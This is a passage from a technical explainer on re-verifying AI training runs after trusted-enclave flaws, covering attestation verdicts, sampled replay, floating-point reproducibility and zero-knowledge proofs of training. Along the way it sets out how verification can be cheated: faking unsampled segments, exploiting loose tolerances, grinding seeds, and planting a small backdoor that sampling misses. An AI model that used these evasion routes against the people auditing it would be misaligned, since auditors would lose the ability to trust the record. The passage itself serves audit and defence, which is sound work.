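An attestation *stands* if the auditor can still rely on all four of its claims. It *stands for some claims* if the flaw defeated only the others. If it is *suspended*, nobody should rely on the doubtful claims until someone has re-verified the run. It is *void* if the auditor can't distinguish its quotes from forgeries and so gives them no weight.

A void attestation doesn't mean the run was dishonest. The developer can still have the run re-verified, but the result will be new evidence that doesn't depend on the old quotes. Timestamped commitments still have some value, because they record what the developer claimed in April and prevent it from changing those claims later.

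| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The signature is invalid, or the measurements belong to the wrong software | Void |
| A key leaked, and the quotes have a timestamp from before anyone could have had it | Stands |
| A key leaked, and the quotes have no timestamp, or only one from after the leak | Void |
| A key leaked, and the quotes have a timestamp, but the leak may be older | Suspended |
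| The host could alter the enclave or falsify its measurements, and the exposure window overlaps the run | Suspended |
| The flaw was of that kind, but every host had the fix before the run began and the quotes show it | Stands |
| The flaw only leaked data, and the exposure window overlaps the run | Stands for some claims |

If several rows apply, the auditor keeps the worst result for each claim. The table deals with one flaw at a time, so an attestation that still counts under one row may not count under another.

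For the host whose signing key a thief copied in June, the April check passes and today's check returns Revoked. The attestation still counts if the developer rented the host and has a timestamp from 10 April, and if the cloud company can show that nobody had opened the server before June. All four claims then hold, including secrecy, because a signing key stolen in June doesn't reveal what was in memory in March.

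If the developer owned the host, the timestamp is the same, but the evidence for June comes from the developer. The key may have leaked before training began, so the attestation is suspended. Without a timestamp, the host's quotes are void. The claim of exclusion then fails for the whole model, because every host contributed to the shared weights.

Throughout the 40-day run, hosts that stayed on version 1.5.16 of the TDX module had the integrity flaw that Intel disclosed in February 2026. The attestation is therefore suspended, and a timestamp can't restore it. If every host ran the patched version, 1.5.24, from the start, this flaw is no reason to doubt the run.

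However, version 1.5.24 had its own integrity flaw, which Intel disclosed in August, so under the table that developer's attestation is suspended too. This looks severe, since nobody is known to have exploited the flaw in the spring. A customer choosing between suppliers could reasonably accept the attestation and note the risk. A regulator deciding whether a company trained a powerful model on forbidden data has more to lose and should insist on re-verification. It could start with a small sample of the run and demand more only if something doesn't match.

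Suppose instead that the only flaw let the host read the enclave's memory. The attestation still counts for every claim except secrecy. No later work can restore the secrecy claim, because re-running the training would show how the weights were produced but not who read the hospital's patient records in March. Suspending that claim would therefore only delay its revocation.

This verdict holds only if the leaked memory contained no key that the run relied on, such as a checkpoint-signing key. If it did contain one, the auditor has to treat the case as a key leak that may date back to the start of the run. A timestamp on the final attestation comes too late to rule out such an early leak, so the auditor also has to suspend the claims of origin and exclusion.

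## Re-verifying an old run by replay

A suspended attestation needs evidence from outside the enclave. An auditor can repeat parts of the training on other machines, even months after the run ended, and check whether the same weights come out. A flaw in the original hardware can't affect the result, because the auditor doesn't rely on that hardware or its signatures. But the developer must have kept the run's transcript and must be able to show the auditor the training data. If the data has to stay hidden, the developer would need a cryptographic proof instead.

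### From the commitments to the model in use

The auditor works from the developer's list of commitments. In the invented run, these fix the code, the data, the settings, the initial weights and the checkpoint at the end of each of the 1,000 segments. A replay then has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses segments at random.
2. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the checkpoints from its start and end and the data that training used in between. The auditor hashes these files and compares the hashes with the commitments.
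3. The auditor loads the starting checkpoint on machines it trusts. Besides the weights, the checkpoint must contain the state of the random-number generators and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that influence the next changes to the weights.
4. The auditor runs the committed code to the end of the segment and compares the resulting weights with the committed ones.
5. The auditor checks that all the segments form one chain. The checkpoint that ends one segment must be the one that starts the next, and the last checkpoint must hold the weights of the model in use.

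The fifth step compares only hashes, so the auditor can do it for all 1,000 segments with very little compute, but it is easy to leave out. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replays random training segments of small research models, and notes that its protocol doesn't yet include this check. Under that protocol, a developer could commit to the segments of one run and submit the model from another.

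The auditor should also generate the initial weights itself from the committed random seed. If it accepts the developer's file of initial weights instead, the developer could have started from a model already trained on the publisher's books, and every segment would still replay correctly.

The auditor can hash a published model directly. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the auditor has to get the weights from the developer and can't easily tell whether they were given the right file.

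### What a successful replay restores

Matching segments support the claim of origin, even if the old attestation is void, but they only partly restore the claim of exclusion. If a segment matches, nothing except the committed data changed the weights during it, and the publisher can search that data for its books. But the auditor learns nothing about runs the developer never recorded. For example, every segment would still match if the developer had trained a different model on the books and used it to write some of the committed documents. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which verifies the run a scientist submits but not how the scientist chose its settings.

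Replay can't support the claim about when and where the run took place, because the same computation gives the same weights whether the developer ran it in March in the attested data centre or in May somewhere else.

Replay also cannot restore secrecy, and it somewhat reduces the hospital's privacy because the auditor now needs to see patient records. If training used each record once, an auditor who replays a quarter of the segments sees about a quarter of the data.

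### How many segments to replay

Replaying the whole invented run would take the original cluster another 40 days. An auditor will usually replay a random sample instead and accept some risk of missing a false segment, meaning one whose committed end doesn't follow from its committed start and data. If m of N segments are false and the auditor replays k different ones, the chance of missing them all is:

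P(miss) = C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain only honest segments, and the bottom counts all possible samples. Each segment of the invented run takes 57.6 minutes, or 0.04 days, which gives the following costs:

| False segments out of 1,000 | Replays for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time on the original cluster |
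|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 1.2 days |
| 10 | 258 | 10.3 days |
| 1 | 950 | 38 days |

The auditor needs 368 replays, or 14.7 days, for a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of ten false segments. Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler bound, (1 − s)^k, on the chance that k replays miss every false segment, where s is the share of segments that are false. The bound is slightly pessimistic because it ignores that the auditor never draws the same segment twice. With 1 percent of segments false, it gives 299 replays for a 95 percent chance of detection, instead of 258.

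Their experiments roughly agree with the arithmetic. They trained networks of up to about 500,000 parameters, faked part of some runs, and replayed ten segments of each. The bound predicts that at most 35 percent of runs with a tenth of the segments faked will pass, and between 31 and 49 percent passed, depending on the network type. No runs passed when half of the run was fake.

The same experiments suggest that training logs are poor evidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested three statistical detectors on step-by-step statistics from honest runs and from fakes made by copying genuine statistics and adding a little noise. At best, the detectors rated a faked run as more suspicious than an honest one 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. An auditor should not replay less of a run because the developer's loss curves look smooth.

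Sampling is good at catching a developer who skipped or faked a substantial part of the training, but bad at catching a single malicious change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. One segment of the invented run can hold far more data points than that, and 258 replays have only a 25.8 percent chance of including that segment. A regulator who fears a backdoor has to replay nearly everything or accept that a sample can't rule one out.

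The auditor can replay fewer segments if the exposure window covers only part of the run. Suppose every host received a TDX module that fixed the flaw at the end of day 20. Only the first 500 segments are then in doubt. If ten of them are false, the auditor needs 129 replays, or 5.2 days, for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. This approach relies on the quotes for the second half of the run, so it can't be used if a key has leaked.

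An auditor can also save time by running replays in parallel, since each starts from its own checkpoint and doesn't depend on the others. Donaghy and colleagues want to split the verification of their own model among volunteers, each certifying individual steps out of 80,957. A regulator who relied on volunteers would have to give each step to several of them, because a volunteer can report a match without running the replay.

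### Keeping the choice unpredictable

These probabilities hold only if the developer can't know which segments the auditor will choose. A developer who knows can train those segments honestly and fake the rest, and replaying them won't reveal the fraud. The auditor should therefore choose the segments only after the developer has committed to the whole run.

The claim of origin requires the commitments to come before the auditor chooses what to replay, but they don't have to predate the flaw. An old run usually meets this requirement easily, because the commitments date from April and the auditor chooses in the autumn. Even if the April commitments have no timestamp, the developer can publish them now and the auditor can choose afterwards.

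If the auditor starts choosing segments before training ends, the developer may be able to cheat. Nguyen and colleagues considered revealing the chosen segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer could delete the other checkpoints early. But a developer who knows the total number of checks can tell when the last one has happened and then fake the rest of the run without risk of being caught.

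The random numbers should come from something the developer can't influence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a public ledger. An auditor that doesn't have to prove its own fairness can generate them in private. Calculating the choice of segments from the commitments alone would be a mistake, because the developer could change an irrelevant detail, see which segments came up, and try again. If a false run has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, the developer needs about 20 attempts on average, and each takes little more computation than a new hash.

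The auditor should also count a chosen segment as a failure if the developer reports losing its data. Otherwise a dishonest developer could claim to have lost the data for any segment that doesn't match.

Random checks can also deter cheating. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for outsourced training in which the training company puts down a deposit and loses it if a replay fails. If the deposit is large enough, checking a small sample makes cheating unprofitable. This doesn't help with an old run whose developer didn't expect a replay, so such a run needs a larger sample than one whose developer knew from the start that a check would come.

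### Why the same code gives different weights

An honest replay on a different type of GPU rarely produces end weights that exactly match the committed ones. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of operations affects the result.

If a machine keeps only three significant digits, it adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The same numbers and the same instructions can therefore give different answers, depending on the order of the additions.

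Neural networks consist largely of very long sums. As Donaghy and colleagues explain, a GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. The results differ in their last digits, and the difference grows as it carries over into later training steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that when training steps were recomputed, the gap stayed small in every test but was larger over longer stretches. The invented run's segments last almost an hour, so an auditor should expect visible differences even if the developer was honest.

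Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives identical results on every run with the same machine and software. Donaghy and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee identical results on a different GPU model. If the developer used this mode, the easiest way for the auditor to replay the run is to rent the same model and number of GPUs and install the same software versions. If the developer did not use it, or such GPUs are no longer available, the auditor has to decide how much difference between the original and replayed results to tolerate.

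### How tolerances give a cheater room

In Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer logs checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier re-runs parts of the logged training and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones.

Nguyen and colleagues recount that other researchers soon found ways to construct logs that passed this check with less computation than honest training. According to *PoLO* (2025), the attacks exploit particular verification practices, such as checking only some of the steps or measuring the gap between checkpoints as a single overall distance. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention these weaknesses when they argue for enclaves, but that argument does little to help an auditor whose enclave has failed.

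Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a replayed segment relative to how far training moved the weights:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting checkpoint, w′ the committed end, ŵ the replayed end, and ‖·‖ the distance between two sets of weights. An honest segment gives e near 0. If the developer never ran the segment and committed the starting weights as its end, e is 1. The verifier replays some of its own honest training and sets the limit at ten times the largest error it sees.

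This worked well for two of their three types of network. For the third, an image classifier whose GPU operations don't repeat exactly, the limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One faked run passed because the auditor had drawn the segment in which the developer stopped training. The developer had run 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, below that test's limit of 0.65. With a limit that loose, a developer could leave out part of every segment. About 3 percent of honest runs of this network also failed the replay.

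Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. A gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change each weight should undergo at a given step. They argue that software often caps or rescales gradients before applying them, which can shrink the traces of tampering in the weights. A single overall distance can also hide a large change to a few numbers, so they compare the full distribution of differences. They set the limits for acceptable differences by running the same untampered training on several types of GPU.

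The tests covered language, image and diffusion models and five kinds of attack, including an adaptive one that used knowledge of the limits to stay within them. None succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between saved checkpoints. The adaptive attack did get past Proof-of-Learning, which failed to detect it even when checking every step. The method added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial calibration. It covers only tampering that shows up in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimizer state, so an auditor should compare that part of the checkpoint separately.

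False alarms matter more in a large audit. When Su and colleagues applied their limits to other datasets and GPUs, honest training failed the check 0.055 percent of the time on average and 1.1 percent at worst. If each of 258 replays independently had that average failure rate, an honest developer would have a 13 percent chance of at least one failure. A single mismatch therefore shouldn't decide the case. The auditor should first repeat the segment on the GPU model that the developer used, which ought to remove most of the harmless differences.

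A tolerance can be tighter if it applies to a shorter calculation, because rounding differences build up less. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based partly on the mathematics of rounding and partly on measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation and checks only that, so neither party has to repeat the whole computation.

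### Getting identical bits

Tolerances become unnecessary if the developer and the auditor get exactly the same numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieve this by controlling the rounding. The developer computes with more digits than it needs and rounds the results. Two GPUs disagree only in the last of the extra digits, so they nearly always round to the same value. For the few borderline values, the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log. *TAO* notes that this approach slows computation and requires extra engineering.

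Verde (Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reproducible operators, versions of the basic mathematical operations that give identical bits on every supported machine. Several companies do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. The method requires at least one of the companies to be honest. An auditor and a developer who disagree about an old segment could use the same procedure, with a court's expert as referee.

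Donaghy and colleagues, who work at Gensyn, used such operators to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. The company calls its library RepOps. Several things besides the order of addition had to be the same everywhere:

| Cause of differences | What happens without a fix | What Gensyn did |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Each type of hardware uses its own order | Fixed one order for all hardware |
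| Multiplication followed by addition | Some machines round once and others twice | Made every machine round twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Apple GPUs treat them as zero, but others usually keep them | Treated them as zero everywhere |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different numbers on different hardware | Calculated each number from the seed and its position |
| Size of the cluster | Data order and the way machines combine gradients change | Fixed both, whatever the number of machines |

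An auditor can therefore replay any step of Open-1B on a single computer, even an ordinary CPU or an Apple laptop, by doing the work of the 48 original GPUs one after another. Gensyn published a hash for every step, so the auditor can check whether the result matches exactly. Training stopped several times and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and the team confirmed that the repeated steps produced the same hashes.

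Gensyn reports that RepOps takes about five times as long as optimized PyTorch, the standard training software, on the full cluster, and nearly seven times as long on a single server. At the lower figure, the invented 40-day run would take about 200 days. To save time, the team also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, and the model learned somewhat less well than a comparison model trained at normal precision. These are the company's own measurements. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor should find out whether they may inspect the code before relying on a match.

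When a replay must match the original run bit for bit, replaying a step will reveal even a single altered document used in it, because the comparison allows no tolerance for small differences. Exact matching doesn't change the chance that the auditor's sample includes a tampered step, though, and tampering outside the sample still goes unnoticed.

A developer has to choose rounding logs or reproducible operators before training begins, so neither helps verify a run that used ordinary software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) is more promising for such runs. It uses tests to determine how NVIDIA GPUs round, handle tiny numbers and order additions when they multiply matrices, which makes up most of the computation in training. It can then repeat those multiplications on a CPU, and the results matched bit for bit in every test, across three number formats and three GPU generations, including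 the H100's generation, Hopper.

The method suits old runs because it doesn't require the developer to do anything differently during training. But an exact replay must also reproduce the other operations in each training step and the exchanges between machines, and an ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU. For now, the method may be most useful for settling a dispute over one operation after a faster replay has found a mismatch.

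### Checks with little or no recomputation

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a check that avoids re-running the training steps. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen in training than on similar text it hasn't. The auditor can test each saved checkpoint on the declared data and see whether this advantage appears on the data declared to come just before that checkpoint.

The check can expose a developer who declares data it never used. It is much weaker if the developer used all the declared data and added other data, because the expected pattern is still there. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) criticises it for detecting such additions poorly, and these are the publisher's concern. Su and colleagues' adaptive attack also evaded it in at least one setting. The auditor could still use it as a cheap first check on all 1,000 checkpoints before paying for replays.

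*PoLO* does not use replay. At each stage of training, the developer embeds in the model a watermark (a hidden pattern that a verifier can test for) derived from the previous stage's watermark. The verifier checks for the right watermark and tests the model's accuracy. This avoids attacks on replay, but a model that passes both checks may still have learned from undeclared data, so the method is a poor substitute for replay when verifying the claim of origin.

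Liu and Sharma keep some replay but make it harder to cheat between replays. After every update, their software records a short fingerprint of the weights, calculated by projecting them onto a fixed set of directions. They prove that any change that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once, which an occasional replay is more likely to detect. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

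The practical version has a weakness similar to an enclave's. The program that records the fingerprints runs on the developer's own computer, and its code is obscured so that the developer can't copy or alter it. Liu and Sharma state that they assume this protection holds. If someone breaks it, the developer can forge the record. An auditor should therefore treat the fingerprints as commitments and choose its own segments to replay, instead of relying on replay results from the developer's machine.

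### An enclave that checks an untrusted GPU

Recomputation can also happen inside an enclave during the run. GOAT used this idea in 2020, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models on GPUs without their own protection. It aims to prove that a company used differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one person's record and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so the company has a reason to leave it out.

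The enclave runs on the server's ordinary processor and keeps the official copy of the model. At each step, the GPU calculates the gradient and sends it to the enclave. Only then does the enclave decide at random, with a probability of 10 percent, whether to calculate the gradient again itself. The GPU's owner can't know in advance which steps the enclave will check. With M false steps and a checking probability p, the chance of detection is:

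P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

The chance of detection is 99.5 percent for 50 false steps but only 10 percent for a single one. In tests with language models, the checks added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to training time. Training entirely inside the enclave would have taken eight to nine times as long as on the GPU.

Ge and colleagues chose 50 as their threshold because the attacks they tried, which were meant to make the model more accurate, gained little from fewer than 50 false steps. They don't claim this holds for every attack. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor may need fewer.

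Ge and colleagues' handling of tolerances is worth copying in ordinary replays. The enclave's processor and the GPU round differently, so the enclave has to accept small differences, and a dishonest owner could push the model a little at every step without exceeding the limit. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the differences on the checked steps and stop the run when the total gets too large. An auditor could likewise add up the errors from all 258 replays. Many small errors in the same direction would deserve attention even if each is within the tolerance.

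If the enclave's security fails, the certificate it issued loses its value, because there is no independent evidence that the checks took place. The tests ran on AMD SEV-SNP, the technology that StackWarp, Fabricked and Mior broke. An operator using one of those attacks could skip the checks, change the official copy of the model, or sign a certificate for a run that never took place. A flaw that only leaks data could also be serious, because if it revealed the state of the enclave's random-number generator, the operator could predict which steps could be falsified undetected. Ge and colleagues leave such leaks out of their analysis.

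An auditor can still recalculate any step of an old run on its own machines if the developer kept the seeds, the checkpoints and the gradients that the GPU submitted, and committed to them outside the enclave. The seeds, which the enclave holds, determine the noise and the order of the data. Without the noise seed, the auditor can't tell legitimate noise from tampering, so it can't verify even an honest run this way. A matching replay also doesn't prove that the enclave chose the noise seed at random. An operator who controlled the enclave could have tried many seeds and kept the one whose noise did the least damage to the model.

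## Re-verifying an old run by cryptographic proof

A hospital that no longer trusts the enclave may refuse to let an auditor replay the training on its patient records. The developer can instead repeat the training and send the auditor a zero-knowledge proof of training, a cryptographic proof that the committed weights are the correct result. The auditor can check the proof in seconds, and it reveals nothing else about the records or the weights.

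A developer can make such a proof long after the run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), propose proofs of single training steps, made during the run or afterwards from archived snapshots. For the invented run, the developer could start making proofs in the autumn, using the transcript from March and April.

### The statement and the secret input

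The public part of the statement is the developer's list of commitments. The secret input is the transcript behind them: the data, the weights, the random seeds and the optimizer state. The developer proves that it knows a transcript that matches the commitments and satisfies this equation at every step t:

(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, b_t)

Here w_t stands for the weights, s_t for the state of the optimizer and the random-number generators, b_t for the batch of data, and U for one step of the committed training code. Similarly, the proofs in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reveal short digests of the starting weights, the final weights, the data and the rules for using that data, but hide the training examples, gradients and optimizer states.

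Suppose the operator of one host secretly added documents to the run on 20 March. The weights at the end of that segment then don't follow from the committed starting state and data, so the developer can't produce a valid proof. An honest developer would discover the tampering when it reran the segment for the proof, because the rerun would give different weights.

Before the developer can prove anything about an old run, it has to rerun each segment, because it saved checkpoints only at the ends of segments and the proof also needs the values in between. If GPU rounding makes the rerun end in slightly different weights, the proof fails even though the developer was honest.

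The proof must also show that the hidden weights match the hashes from April. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that SHA-256, a common hash function, requires about 7,500 constraints (equations the proof must cover) for each 64-byte block of input. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights fill about 219 million blocks and need 1.6 trillion constraints per checkpoint. Other hash functions take much less computation to prove, but the developer can't switch to one after the run.

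### How a training step becomes a proof

The developer first translates the training step into constraints over a finite field, whose whole numbers wrap around at a large prime as hours do at twelve. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *zkLoRA*, using a system now called VeriLoRA.

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor verify a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten. In each round the developer sends a short polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 1, and the auditor replies with a random number to put in for x. To defend a false sum, the developer has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in any one round the false polynomial escapes with a probability of at most:

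P(escape) = d / |F|

Here |F| is the number of elements in the field. With degree 2 and |F| about 2^256, the chance is about 1 in 2^255.

After the last round, the auditor needs only the value of each matrix's polynomial at one random point. The developer supplies these values with evidence that they match its commitments, so it can't invent them to suit the auditor's random numbers.

Functions such as exponentials don't translate into short equations, so the developer instead proves that every input-output pair in the step appears in a public table of correct pairs. The auditor doesn't have to take part live, because a hash of the messages so far can supply the random numbers. The exchange then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

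### Joining the steps

A long run has hundreds of thousands of steps, and an auditor wouldn't want a separate proof for each. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen that produces a single proof for the whole run. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can prove that the check was done correctly. Each step's proof shows that the step is correct and that the previous step's proof passed its check, so the last proof covers every step. It is 1.63 megabytes however many steps there were.

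Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested joining the proofs in a tree. This suits an old run, because the developer already has the checkpoints and can prove many segments at once on different machines before combining the results. The developer could also skip the joining and hand over 1,000 proofs, one for each segment. The auditor would then compare hashes to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, as in a replay.

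### What the auditor still has to trust

The developer can make the proof on the same hosts whose enclaves failed. Someone who controls those hosts can stop or corrupt the proof, but can't make a false one pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, not on trust in a chip vendor. The main assumption is that nobody can find two different sets of data that match the same commitment.

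The auditor also relies on the software that checks the proof, and must confirm that the constraints describe the right training program. A valid proof about the wrong program doesn't help the auditor, just as a valid quote doesn't help if the enclave ran the wrong training script.

If a proof has to last for decades, the cryptography it relies on matters. Large quantum computers could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that many proof systems use, but systems built on hashes would probably withstand them. A timestamp showing that the proof existed before anyone had such a computer would protect it, just as a timestamp from before a key leak protects an attestation quote.

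The proof hides the data from the auditor but not from the machine that produces it. A developer who runs the prover on a host that leaks the contents of its memory may expose the patient records a second time.

Checking a quote takes far less computation than training a model, so some developers may prefer to prove only that they hold a quote that passed verification with April's collateral. The proof would be sound, but a quote forged with a stolen key would also satisfy it. The proof could even be less useful than the quote itself, because if it hides the machine's certificate, the auditor can't look for the certificate's serial number on a later revocation list.

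### When a proof is better than a replay

If the auditor is allowed to see the data and the weights, replay is the better choice because it takes far less computation than a proof. The extra computation is justified mainly when the auditor is not allowed to see them, since even a sampled replay exposes some of the hospital's records, while a proof of the whole run exposes none.

It is harder for a publisher to search the training data for its books if the data stays hidden. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that addresses this in two stages. The developer first commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later request the result of any function of the hidden data or weights, with a proof that the result is correct. The publisher could ask how many passages from its books appear in the training set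 and learn only the number.

A proof is also useful when a developer has to convince many people. A replay convinces the auditor who ran it, but everyone else has to trust that auditor or pay for another replay. The developer can instead publish one proof that every regulator and customer can check. The developer does almost all the computation, since checking a Kaizen proof takes 130 milliseconds.

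Proofs can also help with the last link in the chain, between the committed weights and the model that customers use. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the auditor can send it a prompt and ask for a proof that the committed weights give the same answer. According to Xia and colleagues, the zkLLM system takes just under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) correctly.

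*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs don't hide the training procedure, because the procedure is part of what the auditor checks. Developers may dislike this, since the procedure is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to keep the model's architecture secret by putting its description into the hidden input, but they have not built this yet.

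### What the existing systems can prove

Kaizen was a large advance in 2024, but it was tested on a small model, the image classifier VGG-11, with 10 million parameters and 16 images per training step. Each step took 15 minutes to prove, so proving a run of 10,000 steps one after another would take 104 days. *zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, describes a 2023 system that needed less than a second per step for a network with the same number of parameters. That system combines the proofs of many steps without following their order, whereas Kaizen extends one compact proof as training proceeds.

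The systems of 2025 and 2026 handle language models, but none proves a complete training run for a large one. The table's figures for the three newer systems come from Xia and colleagues, and a dash means their comparison gives no figure.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training, with all steps so far in one proof | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | 130 milliseconds |
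| VeriLoRA (2025) | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step | — |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | LoRA fine-tuning, with steps combined into one certificate | — | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 200 milliseconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The main operations of an evaluation, without any training | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds | Under half a second |

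VeriLoRA comes closest to what the invented run needs. It proves the forward pass (the model's predictions), the backward pass (the gradient calculation) and the resulting update. Xia and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,000 times the resources of an ordinary step. Wang co-authored both works, so the estimate isn't independent.

LoRA is also much easier to prove than ordinary training. It adds small matrices to a finished model and trains only those. The billions of original weights stay fixed, so the developer can reuse one commitment to them. In the invented run, every weight may change at every step, so the developer would have to commit to all 7 billion repeatedly. A factor of 1,000 is therefore probably optimistic for that run.

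*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a committed model performs on text that the auditor chooses after the commitment. Although the name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, the system doesn't prove how the model was trained, because proving every backward pass of a large model is impractical with current techniques. The paper reports times for separate operations, not for one complete proof. A publisher could use the method to measure how well a hidden model predicts passages from the publisher's books, since unusually good predictions suggest that the model has seen them. That would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't restore the claim about the model's origin.

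The overhead of such proofs is often quoted as 518 to 4,200 times the training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues repeat this range in their paper on EVOLVE to explain why they prefer enclaves, and credit it to a 2023 paper by Garg and colleagues, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* introduced the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training and tested it on logistic regression, a simple statistical model without the layers of a neural network. The range fairly describes that experiment, but it can't be applied to a language model, which has different operations and needs different proof techniques. VeriLoRA's factor of 1,000 falls within the range only by coincidence.

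Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving a training run takes so much computation. Training uses 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with numbers of about 256 bits. Until very recently, proof systems could not use a GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that make training fast. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For a single LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time.

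### What a proof of the invented run would cost

If proving takes 1,000 times the original computation, the same cluster would need 40 days to prove a single 57.6-minute segment, as long as the whole run took. Proving all 1,000 segments would take almost 110 years. More machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

A random sample of 29 segments would probably expose a developer who faked a tenth of the run. Replaying the sample takes 1.2 days, but proving even this much of the run would take more than three years.

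The computation required could be far greater. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that proofs of this kind multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one segment would take as much computation as 500 complete runs. The same researchers think a different design could avoid most of this extra computation, but their own figures are also estimates so far.

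### Rounding and exact arithmetic

Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, so it doesn't reproduce a GPU's rounding. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured therefore convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers and prove the converted computation. A developer who plans for a proof can allow for this conversion before training starts. The invented run has already finished, and its committed weights came from rounded GPU arithmetic. If the developer proves a fixed-point version of a segment, the result will differ slightly from the committed checkpoint, so even an honest run will fail an exact comparison.

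The developer could instead prove that the committed checkpoint is close to the fixed-point result. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* gives a guarantee of this kind, which holds only within the tolerances of its approximations. As with replay, a tolerance leaves some room for cheating, but the cheating is harder to detect here because the auditor can't inspect the hidden weights for suspicious differences. The developer would also have to prove something about the pattern of differences.

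Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the rounding itself. They split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and add constraints that follow the standard rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. Each multiplication with its addition takes about 90 constraints. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices involves about 69 billion such operations, or 6.2 trillion constraints. With exact arithmetic, the work required for sumcheck grows only with the size of the matrices, each of which has about 17 million entries. This saving is lost when the GPU rounds after each addition.

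To reduce computation, the proof covers only a random sample of the entries in each result. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has at most about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same sample has a 37 percent chance of finding an error. Sampling therefore protects well against a developer who skipped work, but less well against one who deliberately changed a few numbers.

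The constraints must also match the arithmetic the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that the GPU adds the products one after another and rounds in the standard way, but an old run's GPUs may have used another order. *Hawkeye* reproduced NVIDIA's matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU, and its tests could supply the correct rules, but someone would still have to turn those rules into constraints.

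Their design won't make it possible to re-verify many old runs soon. They expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they still have to solve several problems, including how to prove the backward pass at a useful scale. The design also relies on hashes of intermediate results from every step and an independent record of the traffic between machines, which the developer of an old run probably didn't keep.

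Another approach is to design proofs that allow for rounding from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that an approximate version of sumcheck might make large matrix multiplications practical to prove again. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) also develops proofs for approximate calculations, but one quantity in its analysis grows as the 29th power of another, so the work is of theoretical interest for now.

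### Proving only the disputed segments

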